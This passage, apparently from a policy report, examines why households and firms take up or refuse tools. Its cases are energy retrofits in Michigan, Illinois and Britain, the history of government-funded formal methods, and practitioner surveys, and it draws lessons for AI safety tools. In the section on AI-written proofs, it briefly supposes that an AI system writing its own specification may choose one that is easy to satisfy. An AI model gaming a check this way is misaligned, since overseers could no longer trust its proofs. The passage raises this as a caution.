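The economists used the same random assignment to estimate how much energy the retrofits saved. They compared the bills of all the encouraged households with those of all the others, and attributed the difference to the roughly 5% of households that got a retrofit because of the campaign. This avoids comparing applicants with non-applicants, who might have used energy differently even without the retrofits.

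| | Projected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved per year (million British thermal units) | 56 | 17 |
| Money saved per year | $653 | About $233 |
| Lifetime savings, discounted at 3% a year | $9,810 | $2,920 |
| Annual return if the household had paid | 11.9% | −2.3% |

The energy improvements in these homes cost $4,585 on average. At the 6% discount rate that Fowlie and colleagues prefer, the measured savings are worth $2,349, about half the cost. Retail energy prices include fixed costs, such as pipes and power lines, that remain when one household uses less. After adjusting for these costs and counting the benefit of reduced pollution, the team estimates the return to society at −7.8% a year.

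The central estimate is a 20% cut in energy use, but so few households responded to the campaign that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 36%. At the top of that range, the savings would nearly cover the cost, but they would still be only about half of what the model projected. So the experiment gives stronger evidence that the projections were too high than that the retrofits lost money. A second, non-randomised comparison, between applicants who had received a retrofit and applicants who hadn't, strengthens the evidence that the retrofits lost money. It found savings of only 8% to 10%, with a much smaller margin of error.

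Critics had several explanations that would make the retrofits look better. One was the rebound effect, in which people turn up their heating because it has become cheaper, and so take part of the benefit as warmth. Surveyors measured temperatures in several hundred homes and found retrofitted ones about 0.65°F warmer, a difference that could be due to chance. The economists value that extra warmth at less than $2 a year. Another explanation was that a government programme overpays, but three of four common improvements cost less in Michigan than in a similar programme in Wisconsin, and the fourth cost about the same. A third was that contractors hired in a hurry with stimulus money were inexperienced. The team found no link between experience and savings, though it calls its measure of experience imperfect.

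Health benefits are harder to dismiss. The Department of Energy's evaluation valued the deaths prevented by a typical retrofit at nearly $5,000, more than the energy improvements cost. Fowlie and colleagues traced that figure to a survey question about whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too hot or cold, and a series of assumptions built on the answers. They give good reasons for rejecting the figure, but they did not measure health.

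*Is Weatherization Cost-Effective?*, in the trade publication Green Building Advisor, objected to headlines that used data from five Michigan agencies to judge home efficiency everywhere. The experiment covered the territory of only two of those agencies. The article also quoted an assessment that virtually all studies of the programme up to 2005 had found it moderately cost-effective. These are fair reasons for caution about the size of the loss, but savings have fallen short of projections in many places. Allcott and Greenstone's *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Residential Energy Efficiency Programs* found that two home retrofit programmes delivered 68% of the savings promised to participants. *Energy Efficiency Delivers Lower than Expected Savings*, an overview from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, covers nine evaluations in the United States and Mexico and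 reports that programmes save substantially less than promised.

### Where the missing savings went

Energy savings can differ from projections because the audit model is wrong about the house, the contractor does the job badly, or the residents change their habits. *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (Christensen, Francisco and colleagues, 2021) tries to measure all three in the Illinois branch of the weatherization programme. It uses energy bills from more than 9,800 homes, with records of the work done on each home and the contractor who did it.

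Every home in the data got a retrofit, so there was no untreated group. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on bills from before the work and used it to predict what each home would have consumed afterwards without a retrofit. Actual consumption was about 15% below that prediction. The engineering model had projected a 29% reduction, so the homes achieved about 51% of the projected savings.

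Errors in the projections could explain up to 41% of the shortfall, and most of that came from wall insulation. Homes with more than $300 spent on their walls fell short of their projections by 13 to 20 percentage points more than similar homes with no wall spending. These errors include those caused by wrong assumptions in the software, inspectors' mistakes in measuring the house, and features of the house that inspectors couldn't see.

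Workmanship could explain up to 43% of the shortfall. The researchers predicted each contractor's quality partly from the savings in its previous year's jobs, which helps to separate skill from luck in the houses it was given. They then calculated what would happen if all 97 contractors performed as well as the top 5%, which is a demanding standard. Bringing everyone up to the level of the top quarter would close only 16% of the shortfall. The importance of workmanship is one reason to experiment with how contractors are paid, as Christensen, Francisco and Myers (2025) later did with piece rates for sealing draughts.

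Changed behaviour accounted for about 6% of the shortfall. The researchers had no thermostat readings from before and after the work, so they took a plausible temperature increase from a national study and calculated its effect on fuel use. The three percentages are upper limits, and they can overlap because a poorly installed wall may also be one for which the model's prediction was wrong, so they can't be added up to explain 90% of the shortfall.

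The Illinois results are also better than Michigan's. About 42% of homes saved society more than their energy improvements cost, or 53% when the researchers valued the savings at household energy prices. At those prices, the average home had a net gain of $232. The difference from Michigan is partly due to assumptions, because Christensen and colleagues used a 3% discount rate and assumed a much longer life for insulation than the programme's own model did. But the variation between homes matters more here than the average. The least rewarding quarter of homes returned about $0.45 in energy benefits for each dollar spent, and the most rewarding quarter about $1.55. Households that doubted the retrofit would pay for itself were therefore right only in some cases.

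### Whether the households that declined were right

People who have to pay for their own retrofits lose money at a return of −2.3%, so low sales to them need no psychological explanation. Fowlie and colleagues make a good argument about these people when they write that there "may not be much of an efficiency gap to explain". The argument does not show that Michigan's households refused retrofits because they judged them a bad product, since those households did not have to pay.

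It doesn't settle the matter for people who were offered a free retrofit. They didn't have to recover $4,585, only to be compensated for their trouble. About four in ten encouraged applicants got a retrofit, so an application was worth roughly 40% of $2,349, or about $940. For a family that could borrow only at 10% and expected to move after ten years, it was worth closer to $570. Many people would fill in the forms for less than that, and they would face the disruption of building work only if the application succeeded. Some households also stood to get a new furnace, which has benefits besides its effect on fuel use.

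So a household could have been right to distrust the projections and still wrong to refuse the retrofit. Cutting the projected savings by two-thirds would have been about right, but the retrofit would still have saved the household more than $200 a year at no monetary cost. Households that never applied hadn't seen a projection for their own home, because the inspector produced it only at the audit, so any doubts they had were about insulation, builders or the government in general.

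Others may have had better reasons to refuse. The savings figure comes from households that the campaign persuaded, and those it failed to persuade might have saved less. Someone caring for a sick relative could reasonably give up large savings to keep builders out of the house. Without a record of what people believed or how much they minded the disruption, nobody can tell how many refusals were mistakes.

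Each extra retrofit cost taxpayers $4,585 in energy improvements, and recruitment would have cost about $1,240 more, for energy savings worth $2,349. On those figures, a government that had copied the campaign across the state would have increased its losses by persuading reluctant households to take part. The campaign raised take-up at least sixfold before anyone had measured whether the retrofits saved as much as the model projected.

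### Loans under Britain's Green Deal

Britain tried to remove the upfront cost without giving the product away. Under the Green Deal, launched in January 2013, a household could borrow the price of insulation or a new boiler and repay it through its electricity bill. The debt stayed with the house when the owner moved. A "golden rule" limited repayments to the estimated energy savings, so in principle the household would never be worse off.

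The government stopped funding the scheme in July 2015, and the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, reviewed it the following year in *Green Deal and Energy Company Obligation*. Only about 14,000 households had taken out loans. The scheme had cost taxpayers £240 million, including grants meant to stimulate demand, or about £17,000 per loan. The auditors concluded that it had produced no additional energy savings because its design and implementation had not persuaded householders that the improvements were worth paying for.

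That verdict may reflect objections to the loan as well as doubt about the product. Households may dislike debt, find the interest too high, or worry about selling a house with a charge attached to its electricity meter. Doubt about the savings is also a stronger reason to refuse a loan than to refuse free work. A household that repays £100 a year and saves only £50 loses £50 a year, while the Michigan household, which got the work free, would gain £50 a year from the same insulation.

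The Green Deal therefore provides little evidence of how people respond to a price of zero. The Energy Company Obligation, a second scheme from the same period, is more informative. It required large energy suppliers to pay for improvements in people's homes, often in full, and it accounted for nearly all the work done under the two schemes. Many households that would not borrow for insulation were evidently willing to accept it for free. But the suppliers faced penalties for missing their targets, so they had a strong reason to look for willing households, which may have mattered as much as the price.

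### From insulation to software

Much like Michigan's agencies before the trial, an institute whose free evaluation suite has few users knows that uptake is low and has several possible explanations. The Michigan campaign shows that help and persuasion can multiply applications without reaching most eligible people, and that the effort can cost a fifth as much as the product. The institute would learn more from counting each stage separately than from one overall figure. In Michigan, the largest losses came before the application, but many willing households were lost later through no choice of their own.

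Most of the work for a Michigan household came at the start, because the government had to check who was eligible, whereas most of the work with an evaluation suite comes after installation. Help with installing the suite would therefore remove only a small part of the work. Red teaming is closer to a retrofit, since the company must let outsiders in and put up with the disruption while they work.

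Take-up is also a reasonable measure of success for a retrofit, because insulation keeps working without anyone's attention, but it is a poor measure for a safety tool, which a company can install and ignore. The contractors in Illinois are a better comparison for AI companies than the households are, because the contractors installed the same kinds of insulation with very different results. Two companies running the same test suite could differ at least as much.

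The case for measuring a product's performance before promoting it carries over most directly to AI safety tools. The retrofit models had official approval and had been used for decades, yet measured savings were only about a third of the projections in Michigan and half in Illinois. Energy researchers discovered this because every home has a meter. No equivalent meter records the accidents a safety tool prevents, so a toolmaker's overestimate could last much longer. Developers are reasonable to discount a toolmaker's claims, as Michigan homeowners should have discounted the projected savings, but the Michigan figures don't show how large the discount should be.

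Firms differ from low-income households in ways that could raise or lower take-up. They employ specialists who can read a tool's code, and they can apply what they learn about the tool to many products. But several people must agree before a firm adopts a tool, and much of the benefit goes to outsiders, whereas a Michigan family kept all the savings on its energy bill.

Researchers could run a similar trial with software companies. If a suite is free to everyone, they could offer an engineer's help to a randomly chosen group of companies. The trial would have to use downstream developers, because there are too few frontier developers. With about 90 companies in each group, researchers would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in use as large as the rise in Michigan's applications, from 2% to 15%. They would also need to ask each company beforehand how likely it thought the suite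 was to find a serious fault. Nobody asked the Michigan households a comparable question.

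## Government-funded formal methods as a case history

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying software or hardware and proving that it meets the specification. The US and British governments have funded them since the 1970s, but most companies still don't use them. They are a closer comparison for AI safety tools than insulation is because, as with AI safety tools, the potential users are technology companies and the main benefit is avoiding accidents. In one of the best-documented cases, the manager who cancelled a nearly finished product had worked on secure computing for almost twenty years and had helped to review the government's criteria for it. His background makes it harder to cite this history as a precedent for AI developers ignoring tools they distrust.

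### What a proof establishes

Suppose an insulin pump contains a short routine that limits each dose. If the requested dose is more than 10 units, the routine orders 10. Otherwise it orders the amount requested. The specification is that the routine never orders more than 10 units.

The proof has two cases. If the request is above 10, the routine orders 10. If the request is 10 or less, the routine orders that amount, which is within the limit. These cases cover every possible request, whereas testing a thousand requests would prove nothing about the others. Proofs about real programs are far too long to check by eye, so a separate program checks each step.

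The proof doesn't show that the specification is right. This specification sets no limit on how often the pump delivers a dose, so a patient could receive 10 units every minute. It allows a request for −5 units, and a routine that never ordered any insulin would satisfy it. The proof also depends on assumptions about the environment. If the pump's motor delivers twice what the routine orders, or a faulty memory chip changes the number after the check, the patient may get a dangerous dose even though every step of the proof is correct.

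Specialists have run into both problems. In the 1970s and 1980s, US military computer security relied on the Bell–LaPadula model, a set of mathematical rules meant to stop secret data from reaching people without clearance. In 1985 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory claimed that the model's main security theorem held for a plainly insecure system. This system responded to any request by lowering every user and file to the lowest security level, so nothing was secret any more.

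Incorrect assumptions caused trouble for CompCert, a compiler with a proof that it preserves a program's meaning when translating it into machine instructions. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes tests in which John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, fed randomly generated programs to various compilers and reported 325 bugs. Some were in CompCert, but only in a part the proof didn't cover and in the assumed model of the hardware. The tests found no wrong translations in the part the proof covered, after about six years of processor time. The proof was therefore valuable, but it didn't guarantee that the whole compiler was correct.

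### The Orange Book and its top class

In the 1970s, US defence agencies wanted computers that could hold data at several levels of secrecy while people with different clearances used them. At first they paid research contractors to build such systems. Late in the decade the Department of Defense switched to a plan in which it would publish security criteria, computer companies would build products to meet them, and a government centre would evaluate the results.

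That centre, part of the National Security Agency, published the criteria in 1983 in a document known as the Orange Book. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) lists the evaluations the centre completed, including repeat evaluations of new versions of the same products.

| Class | Main requirement added | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control who sees their files | 1 |
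| C2 | Tighter access controls and an audit record | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels on data, with rules that users can't override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Formal verification that the specification fits the model | 4 |

Even A1 required a proof only about the design, and developers didn't have to prove that their code followed it. Drafts of the Orange Book had included a higher class that required verified code, but most projects couldn't have managed this. In one of the few projects that finished such a proof, trained specialists verified between two and six lines of code per working day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. SCOMP, a secure computer made by Honeywell, had about 10,000 lines of code in its kernel, the core of the operating system on which everything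 else depends. At the same rate, one specialist would have needed between 7 and 22 years to verify it.

The government provided the evaluators, but vendors had to prepare their products for evaluation. According to Lipner, evaluators insisted on design documents even for classes C2 and B1, where the Orange Book required little documentation. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but didn't guide the engineers building the product, which made this a form of nominal use.

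Vendors also couldn't predict what evaluators would require. One evaluator wrote on a discussion forum that "security relevant" meant anything the evaluation community felt might be relevant. IBM had expected a C2 rating for RACF, its mainframe security product, but received C1. Discussion at the time focused on RACF's failure to keep data from deleted files out of new ones. IBM's engineers thought fixing this would slow the system too much.

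SCOMP was the first product to reach A1. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even on it. When the company planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3. Honeywell decided to do no more formal work and aimed for B3.

The government itself was an unreliable customer, because agencies would ask for strong security in requests for proposals and then waive or weaken the requirement. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to records than about leaks, and had no military clearance system. Lipner also cites an experiment by the Naval Research Laboratory in which a message system based on the Bell–LaPadula model was almost unusable. Many potential customers were therefore right to think that the top classes didn't suit them, even if the proofs were sound.

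The government had more success when it required agencies to use evaluated products. A 1987 policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92", told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Completed evaluations rose from four in 1990 to 17 in 1994, most of them in the lower classes. Most vendors could reach C2 with their standard operating systems, so they didn't have to build a separate product for a small market. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added the same security features anyway.

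He concludes that the Orange Book's costs probably outweighed its benefits. In the late 1990s, researchers looking for security flaws showed that evaluated commercial products resisted attack no better than unevaluated ones. That is good evidence against the evaluation process as a whole, but weak evidence against formal verification, because very few of the evaluated products had been formally verified.

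### DEC's cancelled security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then a major computer manufacturer, wanted an A1 rating for a security kernel for its VAX computers. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes a design that divided one VAX into isolated virtual machines, each able to run DEC's usual operating systems, so customers could have kept their existing applications. DEC conceived the project in 1981, had a prototype running by 1984, began full customer trials in late 1989 and cancelled the product in 1990.

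Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the kernel because he decided that too few customers would buy it. The VAX model it ran on was nearing the end of its life, the kernel didn't support Ethernet, and customers were moving from large shared computers to individual workstations. US export controls would also have obstructed sales, even to close NATO allies. Doubts about verification weren't the reason, since the team believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating and the customer trials went well.

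Honeywell's poor sales and its own market research support Lipner's judgement that there were too few potential customers, although some of his colleagues disagreed and he may prefer to blame the market for the failure of a project he ran. DEC was also unlikely to recover its costs, since the product was late and fixing its remaining problems would have required more money.

The proof accounts for only part of the delay. DEC never completed the formal specification, which would have exceeded 12,000 lines, and the kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements. Free evaluation didn't compensate the company for eight years of development or for missing the market. A guaranteed government order would have addressed its reason for cancelling more directly.

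### VIPER and the meaning of "proved"

In Britain, Ministry of Defence researchers designed VIPER, a microprocessor for systems whose failure could kill people. The ministry funded the design and verification, and in January 1988 it licensed Charter Technologies to exploit the work commercially. VIPER was promoted as having a formal specification and a proof that the chip conformed to it.

NASA commissioned an independent review. *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) found too little evidence of a proof that the arrangement of logic gates implemented the top-level specification. The formal proofs at the upper levels were incomplete. At the lowest level, the designers had relied on simulations generated by a hand-written program, although they later repeated this work with a different method.

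The top-level specification also had gaps. It didn't cover what happened after a reset, or the important safety feature that stopped VIPER if its memory failed to respond in time. It didn't establish that the chip's addition operation gave the right result for signed numbers, which can be positive or negative, so programmers had no formal basis for proving that a VIPER program added two such numbers correctly.

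Brock and Hunt compared VIPER unfavourably with the FM8502, a processor whose specification did cover resets and memory delays. They might have had a reason to be critical, since their employer, Computational Logic, worked in the same field. But Avra Cohn, the Cambridge researcher who did much of VIPER's formal verification, had already warned in 1988 that the claims were misleading. VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, accepted in a foreword to the NASA report that no one could strictly claim a mathematical proof of a physical device.

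The dispute soon affected customers. Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, forwarded a Computer Weekly article about Teknis, an Australian company using VIPER in a railway signalling project worth A$12 million. About 18 months into the work, Teknis learned of the criticisms and threatened to sue Charter and the ministry for misrepresentation. Charter claimed it had not seen Cohn's report until mid-1989. Marconi, which was making prototype chips, had no commercial orders.

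Charter later sued the ministry but went into liquidation before a court could rule on what "proved" meant. By June 1991 an MP had asked in the UK Parliament about the company's liquidators. Taxpayers had paid for the research, but companies that relied on the publicity bore much of the cost of the dispute.

The ministry said no VIPER chip was known to have failed, so customers could reasonably doubt the claim of proof without concluding that the chip was unsafe. Teknis had already adopted VIPER, and its confidence fell when it learned that the evidence was weaker than the publicity had implied. A more modest claim might have attracted fewer customers at first, but it would have given them less reason for distrust later.

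### From NASA Langley to HACMS

NASA's Langley Research Center, which supported the VIPER review, also ran a programme to bring formal methods into aerospace. It paid specialists to work with companies, which gave the companies access to scarce skills as well as research. Ricky Butler of NASA presented the programme's strategy and accomplishments at a 1995 conference. The published *Conference Report* summarizes his talk but doesn't include how many companies continued at their own expense, which would measure success better than the number that took part. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company that had worked with NASA, was building formal tools two decades later, but again for a government programme.

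That programme was High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It aimed to build software that would prevent attackers from taking over vehicles remotely. DARPA began by giving professional testers six weeks with several vehicles, along with their documentation and source code. The testers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. In one demonstration they took control of a flying quadcopter and crashed the operator's computer.

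Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software. They proved that it would reject messages without the right credentials and that it was free of the memory errors that hackers often exploit. The testers got another six weeks with the source code, and this time they couldn't break in.

In the next, harder test, the researchers divided one of the quadcopter's computers into two partitions, separated by a verified kernel called seL4. One held the critical software, and the other held an ordinary Linux system to represent the unverified code in real vehicles. The testers received full administrator access to the Linux partition and could destroy the camera application running there, but they couldn't escape from the partition or disrupt the flight. Boeing used a similar arrangement in an optionally piloted helicopter, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

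Fisher and colleagues worked on the programme or for DARPA, and the tests excluded hardware faults and attacks requiring physical access. The attackers also had only six weeks, and a determined government might spend longer. Even so, skilled attackers had an unusually good opportunity to defeat the software and failed. This is much better evidence than the Orange Book's evaluators had when they approved a vendor's design documents.

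The seL4 team spent two person-years designing and writing its kernel, 11 proving it correct, and another nine improving the tools. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, so the proof work covered roughly four lines per person per working day, which is within the range that specialists achieved in the early 1980s. The comparison is crude, because the seL4 proof covers more than many earlier ones and is part of a reusable product. But it suggests that better tools had allowed researchers to prove more about each line without making the work much faster.

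DARPA paid for both the proofs and the attacks, and the companies didn't have to delay a commercial launch to take part. Its later studies applied the methods to ground robots, military trucks, ship controls, weapons and satellites. Every study produced a report, but only some produced a working demonstration. Fisher adds in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the results led Congress to direct the Department of Defense to study tools of this kind. The studies and the directive are signs of interest, but they don't show that military suppliers adopted the tools without special funding.

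Fisher and colleagues hoped that the military would start requiring proofs in its contracts, so that companies would have to develop skills they could also use for civilian products such as pacemakers. DARPA's successor programme, PROVERS, focuses instead on fitting formal tools into normal software development and making them usable by engineers who aren't specialists, which would reduce obstacles to adoption other than price.

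### The value of a fault that never happens

Ray Richards, who managed formal methods work at DARPA, offers an explanation for slow uptake that doesn't depend on doubt about the methods. He argues in *Formal Methods at Scale* that a company needs a measurable return before it changes how it designs products. The savings from formal methods are hard to measure because, although a flaw in a system already in use may cost 300 to 1,000 times as much to fix as one found at the earliest stage of design, nobody can know how much a flaw found early would have cost if engineers had missed it.

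A project's records don't show whether ordinary testing would have caught the flaws a formal tool found, so they don't show how much the tool saved. Suppose the tool finds 40 design flaws that cost $2,000 each to fix. It saved very little if ordinary testing would have caught all 40 a week later, but it saved between $600,000 and $2 million on each flaw that would otherwise have reached customers.

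A manager can therefore be certain that the tool finds faults and still have no reliable estimate of its value. In the adoption formula, *q* is high but *B* is unknown, so telling the manager about the tool's accuracy won't help much. A company could estimate *B* better by checking how many design flaws reached customers in similar projects that didn't use the tool. It could also plant flaws in a product and see which ones its ordinary tests miss, although planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

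Defence contracts make the return smaller as well as harder to measure. According to Richards, the government pays to develop a system and then lets the manufacturer sell it at a reasonable profit. The company can gain from savings during development, but not from savings over the system's later life. It also has to buy and support the tools, retrain engineers and change its design process. Companies regard that process as valuable intellectual property, so they may consider changes to it very risky.

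In the defence industry, formal methods have done better where the benefit is easy to measure. Richards's example is software that generates tests automatically from a formal specification. A manager can compare the hours the software takes with the hours engineers used to spend writing tests. Judging tools this way favours those that make existing work cheaper over those that might prevent a disaster, even if the second kind is worth more.

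### Companies that paid for themselves

Amazon Web Services adopted formal specification after the method exposed serious errors in the company's designs. Its engineers use model checking, in which a program explores the possible states of a simplified description of a system. This takes much less work than proving that all the code is correct. In a passage quoted by Fisher and colleagues, the engineers call testing "inadequate as a method to find subtle errors in design".

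Amazon has unusually strong reasons to look for rare errors. At its scale, a one-in-a-million event can happen every second. The company also runs the systems it checks, so it benefits directly from avoiding an outage in a way that a defence contractor handing a product over to the government does not.

Fisher and colleagues describe how one Amazon engineer persuaded others to try the method. In a tutorial, he avoided the terms "formal methods" and "model checking" and called it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code". They think the neutral name helped people approach it with an open mind. This is some of the clearest evidence in this history that engineers were prejudiced against formal methods, but it is only one anecdote from people who favour the methods, and the demonstrated bugs may have mattered more than the name.

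The British software company Praxis, later Altran UK, sold software developed with formal methods for many years. *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods* (Hall, 2007) reports 0.75 faults per thousand lines of code for a 1992 project and 0.04 for a 1999 project. The average for organisations at the highest level of a standard scale of software process quality was 1.05. Hall also claims that the method cost no more than conventional development of lower quality.

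These figures have weaknesses. Hall had worked on Praxis's projects and strongly supports its approach, and he compares a selected project with averages for other organisations. Praxis's projects may also have had simpler requirements, more patient customers or better engineers. The warranty that Praxis routinely offered on this software is better evidence of its confidence. The company would have had to pay for many of the remaining faults, so it had a financial reason to be right about its methods.

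Hall rejects some of the common claims for formal methods. He doesn't believe proof guarantees correctness, and he calls the aim of proving programs correct "chimerical". In his view, most of the benefit comes from writing a precise specification early, which forces engineers to think about unusual cases and errors before they write the code. In one project, the team found 57 specification errors while designing the system's overall structure, before writing the code. So a company can make good commercial use of formal methods while doubting their supporters' strongest claims.

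### How much doubt explains

Doubt slowed adoption in some cases. Amazon's engineer thought he had to disguise the method's name, and VIPER's customers lost confidence after reading the critics. The DEC and Honeywell cases are little evidence that doubt slowed adoption, because both companies had the expertise to judge the method and dropped their A1 plans when they saw too little demand.

A shortage of skilled people was a separate obstacle, with a 2006 estimate putting the number of experts in formal methods at fewer than 5,000 worldwide. The tools were also poor. SCOMP's developers found them slow and unable to process a complex specification fully, so they had to do tedious analysis by hand. An engineer who had struggled with such tools might well say that formal methods don't work, even though the mathematics was sound and the problem was the software. *Industrial Practice in Formal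 Methods*, a review of 62 industrial projects by Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues, found that complaints about tools had persisted, although most users reported better quality.

Delay could make a good method commercially useless. Blacker, a set of devices to secure a US military network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Its formal methods specialists had found real problems by reading designs and code early. The government had commissioned Blacker and was prepared to wait, but DEC's customers could buy a newer, cheaper and less secure computer in the meantime. AI developers often replace their models within months, so even a six-month evaluation could come too late to affect a release.

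Whether companies were wrong to reject formal methods depends on the period and the product. In the 1980s, the tools were slow, specialists were few, and many customers couldn't use the security model, so refusing an A1 evaluation was probably sensible for most commercial products. By the time of HACMS, researchers had shown that verified software could resist skilled attackers without a noticeable loss of performance. After that, it is harder to defend rejecting verification for a small, critical component, especially one that many products depend on.

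Fisher and colleagues point out that software makers have rarely had to pay for the harm caused by faults in their products, so even a sensible refusal may have been bad for the public. The record doesn't show how many accidents or attacks the rejected products would have prevented, so no one can reliably estimate the public's loss.

### When AI writes the proofs

Language models have recently become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check. This matters for adoption because proof-writing takes so much expert labour. A developer also doesn't have to trust the model that wrote a proof, because the checking program rejects any proof that contains a wrong step.

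Excluding work on tools, the seL4 team needed two person-years to build the kernel and 11 to prove it correct, so verification added 550% to the labour. If AI had cut the proof work by 90%, verification would have added 55%. A company might accept that for software that controls aircraft or protects customers' money, but perhaps not for a cheap entertainment app.

Cheaper proofs don't fix a poor specification. An AI system could correctly prove that the insulin routine never orders more than 10 units at a time, and the patient could still receive that dose every minute. If the system also writes the specification, it may write one that is easy to satisfy. The checker will still accept the proof, so someone who understands insulin and the pump has to decide whether the proved property is the one that matters. Reviewing specifications could become the main cost.

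Cheaper proofs would have helped some of the earlier projects more than others. DEC might have finished its kernel while its hardware was still current, but it would have faced the same export controls and perhaps the same shortage of customers. An AI system might have completed VIPER's missing proofs, but the specification would still have omitted memory failures. HACMS would probably have cost much less, but defence contractors would still have struggled to measure the value of preventing faults.

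If the cost of proof was the main barrier, companies should now begin to verify more critical software without subsidies. If they mainly lacked customers or a financial reason to prevent harm, adoption should rise mostly where a buyer, insurer or regulator asks for verification. Counting proofs won't be enough to distinguish these explanations, because a company can now produce proofs cheaply for publicity. A more useful measure would be how often a failed proof stops a release.

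## What practitioners say in surveys and interviews

Most companies that ignore a safety tool never publish a reason, so researchers have asked engineers, managers and toolmakers directly. People asked about formal methods mostly mention missing skills and awkward tools. People who work with AI benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, complain more often that they can't learn what they need from the results. Business leaders tend to mention a lack of knowledge or money. None of these studies focused on companies that had turned down a free safety tool, so the answers are only indirect evidence of why companies do so.

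### Why companies hold back from formal methods

*Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013) reports a survey of the American aerospace industry funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In open-ended interviews, 31 people at nine companies and government bodies named the barriers they saw, especially in their own organisations. Education was the most common of their 120 answers, with 27 from 20 people, who wanted more experts, more training or a better general understanding of the methods. A poster about the same interviews, *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, gives totals of 20 for tools and 16 for the industrial environment, which includes project schedules, contracts and staff changes.

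Doubt accounted for 8% of the answers, compared with 23% for education. Three of these answers mentioned scepticism about formal methods, and seven said that decision-makers saw no advantage over testing. Five other answers called formal analysis too expensive or too risky. Davis classed the scepticism as a "misconception", although she noted that it sometimes came from past failures. That label isn't always justified, because a manager whose last project with formal methods failed has some evidence for being sceptical.

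Five people complained that the tools weren't user-friendly, and three of them named no other barrier. This is the survey's clearest sign that effort alone can put people off. But Davis chose people with a known interest in formal methods or experience of them, so engineers who had dismissed the methods long before were unlikely to be in the sample. Of the 31 people surveyed, 11 worked for Rockwell Collins, her own employer, and about 58% said their organisation's use of formal methods had grown in the previous five years.

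Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) invited 170 leading specialists to take part in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, and 130 did, including three Turing Award winners. One question was what limits wider adoption by industry. Each expert could select up to 12 of 18 answers, some of which correspond closely to the competing explanations for low use.

| Explanation | Answer on the list | Experts selecting it |
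|---|---|---|
| Skill and effort | Engineers lack proper training | 71.5% |
| Skill and effort | The methods have a steep learning curve | 63.8% |
| Poor tools | Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Lack of private benefit | Many companies pay too little attention to software quality and security | 56.2% |
| Doubt | The methods address only a small part of all problems | 36.9% |
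| Doubt | Other approaches to software quality work better | 13.1% |
| Doubt | The methods focus on the wrong problems | 7.7% |
| Fee | Professional tools are too expensive | 14.6% |

Few experts thought that the price of tools held companies back, which counts against a plan that only subsidizes them. How common doubt appears to be depends on which answers count as doubt. Only about one expert in eight thought that rival approaches work better, but more than a third thought that formal methods leave most problems untouched, and a company could reasonably refuse a tool for that reason. The percentages don't show which obstacle matters most, because experts could select a dozen without ranking them. More than half (58%) said that managers are not aware of formal methods, which is a different obstacle from doubting them.

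These experts were explaining other people's decisions, and they had good reason to think well of their own field. Some 92% said that formal methods can definitely improve safety, but only 27% considered the methods ready for extensive use in industry, while 68% said "only to a limited extent". Two-thirds agreed that academic researchers put too little effort into making tools usable and robust. About 38% thought it definitely or probably possible to design trustworthy systems without formal methods at all. A company that hesitated for these reasons would have agreed with many of the leading specialists.

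### Usefulness, ease of use and the people who leave

The technology acceptance model, published in 1989, predicts that people will use software if they find it useful and easy to use. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) applied this idea in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* to 216 responses to an online questionnaire, collected between August 2017 and March 2019. They concluded that respondents saw formal methods as useful but hard to use.

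The evidence on whether practitioners find formal methods useful is indirect. Gleirscher and Marmsoler asked people whether they intended to use the methods more or less often than before. Most of the changes were increases, and they took this as a sign that people found the methods useful, because earlier research had linked the two. Their inference may well be right, but it can't help explain why people use formal methods, because it is based on what they plan to use. Someone might also plan to use a method more often because a customer has begun to ask for it.

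Respondents rated seven obstacles to ease of use as no issue, a moderate challenge or a tough one. They considered scalability, the ability to handle large and varied systems, the toughest, followed by skills and education. The list did not include a lack of evidence that the methods help, but seven respondents wrote in concerns about evidence, awareness of the benefits or reputation. That is only 3% of the sample, but the share with such concerns is probably higher, because people seldom write in an answer when they can tick one.

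One obstacle on the list, the difficulty of carrying a proof over from a mathematical model to the real system, was close to doubt about the tool itself. This is where CompCert's assumed model of the hardware failed. Respondents who planned to reduce their use of formal methods tended to rate this problem and poor tools as tougher than a lack of skills, while those who planned to maintain or increase their use put scalability and skills first. A survey that mostly reaches continuing users will therefore tend to understate the objections of people who stop using the methods.

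Gleirscher and Marmsoler advertised their survey in professional groups and on specialist mailing lists, and estimated that only 1–2% of the people they reached replied. Most respondents were continuing users, and two-thirds had more than three years' experience of formal methods. Respondents with more experience of a method were more likely to intend to use it again. Experience may increase people's confidence, but people who dislike a method also stop using it before they become experienced.

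### Benchmarks that are easy to run

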